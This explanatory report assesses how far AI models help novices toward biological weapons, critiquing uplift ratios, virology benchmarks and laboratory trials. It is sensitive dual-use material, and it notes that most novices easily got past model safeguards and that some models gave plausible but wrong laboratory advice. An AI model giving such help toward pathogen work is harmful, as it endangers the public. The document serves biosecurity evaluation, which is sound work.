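The problem disappears if scores can exceed 100%, and Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic didn't state the range or publish the marking scheme. "Total uplift" may instead refer to a person's chance of completing the whole path to a weapon, although that fits poorly with a multiplier on a score of 25%. Anthropic did say it used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test results. Suppose a plan has three steps, and a model raises the chance of getting each step right from 50% to 90%. The average score rises by a factor of only 1.8, but the chance of getting all three right rises almost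 sixfold, from 12.5% to about 73%.

On the literal reading, no result could have reached the threshold, so a result below it would provide no reassurance. Anthropic ultimately did not rely on such a result. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them.

A ratio also depends heavily on the comparison group. If Anthropic had recruited more capable people, or if the judges had marked more generously, the baseline would have risen and the largest possible uplift would have shrunk, with no change in the model. In a later Anthropic trial, PhD-level biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well on a virology task as those with only the internet. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, who scored 0.64 of the maximum with a model and 0.37 without one. The ratio was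 lower, at 1.7, but this doesn't show that the newer model helped people less. The gain was 27 percentage points, and with this baseline even a perfect plan would have reached a ratio of only 2.7.

Unlike the 2024 experiments, the Mythos Preview trial found a statistically significant difference, which is evidence that recent models help trained biologists write better protocols, although even the best protocols were not fully viable. Evidence on planning by novices is still limited. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that novices with a model wrote somewhat better plans than those without one, but that even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported much larger gains when novices answered benchmark questions, but answering a question correctly is easier than working out which questions to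 address when planning.

### From a better plan to a working weapon

A planning experiment measures how experts rate a written answer. Using those ratings to estimate danger requires assuming that a better plan makes success more likely, and roughly how much more likely. A marking scheme gives partial credit, but a weapon may fail because of one mistake. If a plan's score rises from 37% to 64% but one fatal error remains, the attack would still fail. A much smaller rise could make the difference between failure and success if the model removes the last fatal error. The average score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it would help if developers also reported how many plans had no critical mistakes.

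The experiments also gave people information, which may be the least scarce kind of help. OpenAI found that the internet held more dangerous material than it had expected, including detailed methods and troubleshooting advice. Because biological attacks have nonetheless been rare, it inferred that the main obstacle is probably something else, such as access to a laboratory or training in microbiology. RAND's judges considered whether a plan was feasible with the resources in the scenario, but nobody had to buy equipment, avoid suspicion or get anything to work in a laboratory.

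Ho and Berg discuss the same gap in terms of physical skills that people learn only by doing, which sceptics regard as a major barrier. Ho and Berg think this barrier may be somewhat overstated, because virologists don't seem to rank manual skill well above the other obstacles, and some tacit knowledge can be put into words. They also note that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the existing tests don't provide strong evidence that models enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they don't rule it out.

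In other respects, a planning experiment may understate what a model can do. OpenAI's participants took a median of about three hours to finish all five tasks, and RAND's had at most 80 hours each, while Anthropic's earlier threshold described someone with up to a year. A determined person could try a step, fail, describe the result to the model and try again. Participants in these experiments handed in written answers, so they had no failed attempts to ask about. A model that was mediocre at planning but very good at diagnosing mistakes would therefore have shown little uplift.

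RAND has since published a much more alarming assessment than its 2024 study. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) use examples to argue that models can already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. This doesn't directly contradict the 2024 study, which covered older models and could have missed a moderate effect. But like the 2023 MIT exercise, the examples don't show how far the same person would have got without the model.

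## Benchmarks of virology and laboratory knowledge

Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies' evaluations in June 2025 and found that benchmarks were the most common kind of biological test. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were parts of WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

A low score on these benchmarks is much more reliable evidence of what a novice could do with the model's help than a high score is.

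### Textbook questions and altered protocols

A group led by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge and to help researchers develop "unlearning", which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. The biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions and the chemistry part has 408. Ho and Berg think many of them read like science quiz questions. OpenAI's o1 scored around 87%, compared with 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

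FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for biology, made LAB-Bench to test whether models could be useful research assistants, not to measure dangerous abilities. Each question has one correct answer, and the topics include protocols, DNA sequences, cloning and reading figures. For ProtocolQA, one part of the benchmark, FutureHouse introduced errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to spot them. OpenAI's o3 scored 78% and human experts averaged 79%.

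Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol. Another problem is that some LAB-Bench questions are online in full. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model's score can overstate its ability if the training data contained similar questions, because the score may partly reflect memorized answers.

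By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered both benchmarks largely saturated. A benchmark is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Models can outscore human experts on a hard benchmark and still be far from saturating it. Ho and Berg named VCT as the only common benchmark not yet saturated.

### How virologists wrote the VCT

SecureBio wanted the VCT to test the kind of help that researchers usually get from colleagues. Most questions describe an experiment and ask what went wrong or what to do next, often with an image of the result. SecureBio chose routine virology techniques because they or closely related methods could also help someone trying to cause harm. It left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

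According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organisation recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six years. Of these, 68 submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts and removed any that they could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

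For a human comparison, SecureBio asked virologists to answer sets of questions matched to their declared specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet and any other resources except language models and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1% on their sets, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in April 2025.

### Why experts score 22%

Strict scoring explains much of why specialists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own field. In the version of the test that SecureBio recommends, each question has four to ten statements, and the person or model gets credit only for selecting all the correct ones and no others. Someone guessing has 15 possible selections on a question with four statements and 1,023 on a question with ten.

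On a question with seven statements, a virologist who judges each one correctly 80% of the time would get the whole question right only 21% of the time (0.8 to the seventh power) if the mistakes are independent. That is close to the experts' real average. Someone who judges 89% of statements correctly would score about 44%, close to o3's result. On this rough picture, o3 makes about one mistake in nine statements and the experts make about one in five. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't mean that experts give bad advice four times out of five, or that o3's advice is twice as good as theirs.

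The answer key also affects experts' scores, because each answer is what a few virologists agreed on, and an expert with a defensible minority view gets no credit. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the consensus of their field, and that leading models are surprisingly good at it. It attributes the models' performance to their having learned from scattered remarks in papers, online forums and patents, which together amount to the "wisdom of the crowd".

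SecureBio describes researchers taking a failed experiment to several colleagues before deciding what to do, so the rule against consulting colleagues put the experts at a disadvantage. A model that outperforms a virologist working alone may only be as good as a group of laboratory colleagues. This matters less for novices, who usually have no such group to ask.

### What it means to beat 94% of experts

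SecureBio also reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. Each expert answered only some of the test's questions, so SecureBio compared each expert's score with o3's score on those same questions.

The panel was small, with three dozen people according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. That fits SecureBio's percentages, since 34 of 36 is 94%. If that count is right, two experts did at least as well as o3. SecureBio found its participants by email and at a virology conference, so they were not a random sample of virologists. If they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the share of virologists o3 would beat would be about 81% to 99%.

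Each expert's score is also a noisy measure of that person's ability. A virologist who would get 22% of such questions right in the long run could easily score anywhere between 5% and 40% on a set of 20 by chance alone. On another SecureBio benchmark, one expert in the comparison had answered only two questions. o3's ranking above 94% of experts is good evidence that it did better than a typical virologist on this test, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

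### Scores in 2026

Every leading model that SecureBio has reported on since then has scored higher. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its biological content filter switched off. The model refused none of the VCT questions and scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the next model, tested without the Codex software that lets it use tools.

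| Model | VCT score | Experts beaten on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (before release) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (before release) | about 54% | not given |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later GPT-5.5, outscored every virologist on the panel. The percentage of experts outscored can't go above 100%, so any stronger model will get the same result, however large its lead.

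The raw score can still rise, and it has gone up by about ten points since o3. But the differences between the newest models are small, and some of them may come from how people run the test. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, matching teams of top virologists, whereas SecureBio had recorded nothing above 52% a month earlier. Different models, tools or settings could explain the gap. SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 does not include chance variation in which questions are on the test, which produces a typical error of nearly three points with 322 questions. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of scores produced by one standard procedure, partly so that it can see when a test saturates.

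The score a model would get by answering every question correctly is unknown, because SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently gave a different answer from the answer key. If the models' answers to some of these questions are right, that score is below 100%, and the gap between it and 54% is smaller than it looks.

SecureBio has also revised the test. The July 2026 version has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on those 107 questions for 13 open-weight models. The top six scored between 50.5% and 56.4%, a spread of about six questions, while experts scored 21.1%. VCT still distinguishes a new model from one released two years ago, but it does little to distinguish between the current leaders.

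### Novices with the models in front of them

None of these scores involves a novice. In February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, partly addressed this. ("In silico" means on a computer.) They gave 57 novices tasks from eight benchmarks, including VCT and LAB-Bench. Some participants could use several leading models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. The others could use the internet but not language models, and had to avoid AI-written summaries in search results, so they are a reasonable stand-in for people with the tools of 2021.

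Ten of the novices had backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science. Over two months they answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without the models. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to work with or without models, usually on a single long task.

Across all tasks, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of percentages. A 5% chance of success is odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of roughly 18%. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate.

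On VCT, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar SecureBio benchmark about viruses of particular concern, the novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. On the fourth, a test of general molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

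These effects are large and hard to explain by chance. However, the results on VCT and the other question-and-answer tests come from only ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so some of the ten may have been unusually good with chatbots. The novices may also have had more time per question than the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes.

VCT was also likely to produce a large ratio because SecureBio had removed every question that non-experts managed to answer by searching the web. Non-experts with only a search engine were therefore almost bound to do badly on the remaining questions. The gain from 5.1% to 27.7% measures how much models help with problems that search can't solve. A real project would also involve many easier problems, where a model would add less.

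One of the long tasks supports this. In a virology design exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models could have helped mostly by finding the paper, which participants already had. The result is less reliable because participants did not receive one required part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

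### The model by itself often did better

Zhang and colleagues also ran the models on the same benchmarks without a human. On most of them, the best model alone scored higher than the novices with access to models. On the molecular biology test, for instance, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as these novices. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general exam, on which the novices did better than any model alone.

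This matters because developers usually have the model's score and want to know how well a novice would do with the model's help. On VCT, o3 scored 43.8% and novices working alone scored 5.1%, a gap of almost 39 points. The novices in the study who had access to o3 and other models gained less than 23 points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test runs, but it suggests that novices got less than two-thirds of the uplift implied by the model's score.

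The loss could easily be greater in a real project. On a benchmark, the novice starts with a clear question, the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, and could copy them all into the chat window.

The loss seems to come partly from misplaced doubt. Of the novices with models, 83% tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. Those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. But the novices with models were also overconfident in general, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely confident. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the Cold War weapons programmes, says in Hindustan Times that a person who needs a model's help can't tell when the help is bad.

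This gap may not protect us for long, because a novice who learns to trust the better model and copy its answer would get the model's score, at least on a written test. Safeguards did little to widen the gap, as about 90% of the novices with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. A model's own score is therefore an unreliable estimate of uplift. It overstates what today's novices get from a model on most of these tests, but on Humanity's Last Exam it understated what people and models achieved together.

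### What low and high scores show about the threshold

A model that can't answer questions about failed experiments is unlikely to guide a novice through a long series of experiments. Being able to answer such questions doesn't show that it could, since the model's knowledge is only part of what the novice needs. Ho and Berg write that poor performance is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while good performance is "highly ambiguous".

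A hypothetical example shows why failing to beat experts on VCT is more informative than beating them. Suppose that before any testing we think there is a 20% chance that a model could significantly help novices. Suppose also that 95% of models that could do so would beat the experts, as would 60% of models that could not. If the model beats the experts, the chance that it could significantly help novices rises only from 20% to 28%. If it does not, the chance falls to 3%.

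A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. On the molecular biology test, Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. On the human pathogen test, it refused over 90%. Reflection AI's scoring for VCT counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a very cautious model can appear to lack knowledge it has. Formatting can also lower a score. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and Reflection AI had to remove it before the scoring program could read them.

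Unlearning creates another exception. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that one unlearning method lowered WMDP scores while leaving a model's general abilities largely intact. But a developer who trains a model to do badly on WMDP can no longer use WMDP as an independent check, because the model may have lost the dangerous knowledge or may only have become worse at questions of that type.

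There is more disagreement about how to interpret a high score. An AI Frontiers commentary written from the test makers' perspective calls VCT "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability". Many of the questions come from problems that the question writers had faced in the lab, and web searches don't solve them. SecureBio adds that the questions cover the points where virologists think a person without experienced guidance is most likely to fail. Ho and Berg agree that VCT is much more informative than the other two benchmarks. When SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model this good at such problems would make them more productive, almost all expected large gains, although none were using language models in their work at the time.

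One objection is that a person must already know a lot to ask a VCT question. For each question, an expert has already picked out the relevant facts and photographed the right thing, and has often narrowed the possible causes to a short list. SecureBio partly accepts this, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point where the question arises. That is plausible, but VCT doesn't test it. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai calls VCT "pretty limited" because it measures only single exchanges. Over a longer conversation, a model could be more useful than its score suggests if it corrects its own mistakes, or less useful if early errors mislead the novice.

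Others doubt that any written test could settle the matter, since it can't measure manual skill. Ho and Berg point out that not all tacit knowledge is manual. Knowing what a strange result probably means is also tacit, and VCT shows that models can put a good deal of this knowledge into words. Ho and Berg conclude that anyone who regarded tacit knowledge in general as the main barrier should now be somewhat more worried. This seems right, but only physical trials, like those researchers have since run, can measure the manual part.

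AI Frontiers complains that some companies' alarm levels are now so high that a real virologist would fall below them and count as harmless, despite plainly having the skills to do serious damage. But virologists' low scores are also a good reason for caution about using VCT to measure danger. People who can grow viruses score 22% on it, while models with no laboratory experience score 54%, so much of what lets a virologist succeed in the laboratory must be something VCT doesn't measure. AI Frontiers therefore goes too far when it says that publicly available models raise the risk "by orders of magnitude". It argues that models could give hundreds of millions of people the skills of a few hundred top virologists, but the test shows only that models can give them the answers.

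Saturation makes the ambiguity worse. In the invented example, the most informative result was a failure to beat the experts, but every leading model now beats them. If practically every new model passes, whether or not it is dangerous, a pass does not change the 20% figure. Developers still report the older tests (xAI lists VCT, WMDP and LAB-Bench for Grok 4.6), but a high score on them no longer distinguishes a model that might cross the threshold from one that would not.

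Models have quickly outscored experts on the harder benchmarks written so far. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested on the human pathogen benchmark scored between 48% and 61%, above the expert figure of 31%. SecureBio wrote questions for World-Class Biology that only a handful of specialists could answer. PhD-level biologists averaged less than 14% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 53%.

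## Trials in physical laboratories

Researchers have run few trials of the manual part of laboratory work, which written tests leave out. In the largest, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those given access to the leading models of mid-2025 did not do significantly better than those without it. But the trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled the success rate, and a later study of its records suggests that both bad advice from the models and a lack of manual skill held participants back.

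### Two pilots with eight and ten people

In 2024, Anthropic asked eight people to carry out some basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift. However, both groups did surprisingly well, and if nearly everyone in the comparison group succeeds, even excellent advice can't raise the success rate by much. The trial was also so small that, if each group had four people, only four successes against none would have been statistically significant. Anthropic thought the trial was more informative about tacit knowledge, which might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested, although it acknowledged that the procedures were fairly basic.

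The US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory began working with OpenAI in July 2024 to assess how GPT-4o could help people with standard laboratory tasks, according to *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a later pilot there, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

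On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 and one of the five without it completed the procedure. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. Chemical analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without. If o1 made no difference, chance would give the o1 group a first-attempt lead at least this large about 26% of the time. Since one person without o1 succeeded on the first attempt, all five people with it would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

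An expert also offered help to anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the results "consistent with" uplift and acknowledge that the study was too small to establish it. Their observations may be more useful than the counts. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. o1's written answers seemed to avoid this problem, but participants said the answers were so long that they slowed the work down.

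Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical significance, because people differ too much and such studies will usually be small. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and turn those points into tests that developers can run on every new model. Such records would help explain how uplift happens. But a developer deciding whether uplift is "significant" as its framework uses the word also needs to estimate how large the uplift is, and that requires many more than ten people.

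### How the Active Site trial worked

Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran its trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The participants were therefore closer to the person described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, who has a basic technical background, than to a complete outsider.

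Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and 76 to work without them. The people with models could use the internet and any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Active Site had chosen these models for their benchmark scores, and they ran without safety classifiers.

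Active Site blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet-only group. This roughly matches OpenAI's 2021 baseline, as in the written tests by Zhang and colleagues. Four of the 76 participants admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone and received no teaching beyond safety training. Active Site told them what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

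The five tasks tested skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used low-risk materials and did not form a single process. The warm-up task was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing ("cell culture"), assemble pieces of DNA ("molecular cloning") and produce a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

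### Results on the planned outcomes

Before the trial began, Active Site registered completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome, or primary endpoint. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without. The table shows this result and the results for each task. A ratio above 1 favours the models.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
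|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) | 0.290 |

If the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The confidence interval is so wide that the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

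Cell culture came closest to showing a clear benefit, but the difference just missed significance at the 5% level. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished every task early, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). Active Site had planned this analysis, but only to support the main one, which counts people who dropped out as failures. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, on the grounds that each measures a separate skill. With four or five tests, one P value of 0.025 is suggestive but far from conclusive.

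People with models also finished cell culture about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02), and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. The analysis of finishing times was also planned, but it was exploratory. Finishing times did not differ significantly on the same measure for any other task.

After the trial ended, Active Site lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because the original target was unrealistic with the materials provided. It also replaced its planned significance test with one better suited to small numbers. It made both changes before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group, so the changes are unlikely to have favoured either group.

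### Analyses added after the trial

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which they had not planned to do. The model treats the effects on different tasks as related, so evidence about one task influences the estimate for another, and it allows for differences in ability between people. They estimated that language models raise the success rate on a "typical" task by a factor of 1.42. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% chance that language models help at all.

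The factor of 1.42 applies to a single task. If language models raised the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by that factor, the chance of completing all three would almost triple. But the estimated ratio for completing the three core tasks in this trial is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is well above the observed ratio of 0.79 because it also draws on results from tasks such as cell culture, where people with models did better. Its reliability depends on whether the effect of models on growing cells helps predict their effect on assembling DNA, and the observed effects on those two tasks were in opposite directions.

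The trial also measured partial progress, using one milestone per task that Active Site had registered in advance. A larger share of people with models than without reached the milestone in cell culture, cloning and RNA measurement, and the shares were nearly equal in virus production, but none of the differences was significant.

In an exploratory analysis, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with models than without them reached the step. The probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This analysis is probably the best evidence in the trial that the models helped, but 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Everyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so an early lead shows up again at later steps.

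The early steps included starting the task and requesting materials. A model that gets people to start sooner may eventually lead to more successes, or those people may only fail sooner. In cloning, people with models were ahead at every step except the last.

### What the null result is worth

When it planned the trial, Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. The actual success rates were far lower. Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the internet-only group's rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to about 17%.

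If we start out thinking it equally likely that models double the odds of success and that they have no effect, this trial's lack of a significant result should lower our belief in a doubling from 50% to about 40%. With 36% power, 64 of 100 trials like this one would find nothing significant if models doubled the odds. With a 5% false-positive rate, 95 of 100 would find nothing significant if models had no effect. Doubling therefore accounts for 64 of the 159 trials without a significant result. The same calculation for a tripling of the odds gives 27 out of 122, or about 22%.

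In general, if *p* is the belief in an effect before the trial, the belief after a non-significant result is

(1 − power) × *p* / [(1 − power) × *p* + 0.95 × (1 − *p*)].

The formula allows only two possibilities, no effect or an effect of exactly the stated size, although the true effect could lie anywhere in between or be negative. It also assumes even odds at the start for convenience. Someone who was 80% sure of a tripling beforehand should still be about 53% sure of it afterwards. The power figures depend on the comparison group's success rate, which the trial measured imprecisely. Five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

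The published power figures also look somewhat high for Fisher's exact test, which Active Site used and which is conservative when successes are rare. A direct calculation for that test gives roughly 25% and 60%. However, the formula uses only the fact that the result was not significant. Twelve successes against five would not have been significant either, but four against five is clearly stronger evidence against a large effect. We can account for this by comparing how likely the exact split of the nine successes would be under each possibility.

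| Information used | Belief in doubled odds, starting from 50% | Belief in tripled odds, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Not significant, published power | 40% | 22% |
| Not significant, power of 25% and 60% | 44% | 30% |
| Exact split, four against five | 30% | 14% |

By any of these calculations, the main result is fairly good evidence against a tripling and weak evidence against a doubling. The results for cell culture and partial progress should make a modest benefit seem more likely again. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims "some confidence" that there was no large effect, which seems about right. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting doubled odds from the same baseline would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had.

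One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result still changed minds because most of the experts and superforecasters who had predicted it expected more uplift. He adds that the field had lacked a measurement of what novices can do without AI, and the trial provided one. Before that, people could disagree about uplift simply because they disagreed about the baseline.

### Wrong advice before the bench work began

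In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study of why the models had not helped more. They used the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what had happened in the cloning task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and then a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer.

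In the original analysis, Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 people with AI models requested materials, and that 56 of those 60 requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task. If all 56 had a workable plan, a lack of practical skill would seem to be the main reason 44 of them failed.

However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what people used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

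By this count, planning and practical work were about equally difficult. Of the 60 people, 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded. The other 17 with workable plans failed, which shows that practical work remained a serious obstacle. The remaining 31 people had plans that no amount of skill could have made work.

Much of the problem with those plans came from the models' advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect advice, and did much worse when a participant's question was badly written. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but because of these errors they were no more likely to request the correct ones. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models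 would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice who followed such an answer could spend days in the laboratory before discovering the mistake.

The 41% is an upper bound on how often people would succeed at the practical part because the 29 were not a random sample of the 60. People who noticed that a model's advice was wrong, or who asked better questions, were probably more careful and capable in general, so the other 31 might well have succeeded less often with a correct plan. Counting only last attempts could also raise the figure, because someone who started with a workable plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure.

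It is not a strict limit, though, because some of the 29 may have found a workable plan only near the end of the eight weeks and would have done better with more time. Chance matters too, since 12 successes out of 29 are compatible with a long-run rate of about 26% to 59%.

To see how much the bad advice could have mattered, suppose that all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded. That would have meant about 25 successes instead of 12, or 32% of the model group. The models would then have raised the success rate by a factor of almost 1.8 over the internet-only group's 18%, instead of slightly lowering it. Since 41% is probably too high, the real gain from correct advice would probably have been smaller, but the example shows that the trial's disappointing result on this task doesn't imply a fixed limit on how much a model can help a novice.

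### What a retest of newer models can't prove

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and suggest that future trials could therefore find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable. Retesting the models is an easy way to check whether one known obstacle has gone, but it can't show that novices with 2026 models would succeed in the laboratory.

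In the trial, a model's answer affected what the participant asked next. A newer model might have given a better first answer, and the old records can't show how the conversation would have continued. The participant might also have ignored the advice, as some novices did with correct answers in the written tests by Zhang and colleagues. Even someone who followed it would have had to do the practical work, which more than half of those with a workable plan failed to complete.

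The choice of questions also favours the newer models. If researchers test new models where old ones failed, the new ones will probably do better, even if they have weaknesses elsewhere that nobody has looked for. Researchers can find those weaknesses only by having people use the new models for the whole job. They would also need a new comparison group to tell how much of any improvement comes from the models rather than from better teaching material online or people's greater experience with AI.

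### What the trials say about tacit knowledge

Some people took the Active Site result as confirming that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The reanalysis supports the second view for part of the cloning task, because choosing pieces of DNA at a computer requires no manual skill. The first view remains plausible for the practical steps that followed.

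Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, accept that know-how matters but doubt that it offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), they argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals may be relying too heavily on people's inexperience. Their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years makes them good judges of how hard the techniques are, but they may have forgotten what it was like not to know them.

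The trial gives some support to Jia and colleagues. Cell culture relies on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture in eight weeks without a teacher or a chatbot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, but it can apparently be shown on video without much difficulty.

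In planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 53% of the internet-only group would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did, although they write that success was much higher than anticipated. They also assumed that 58.5% would complete the cloning task and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. Cell culture, which is supposed to depend most on a trained eye, therefore went about as planned, while the task that began with a difficult choice at a computer went much worse.

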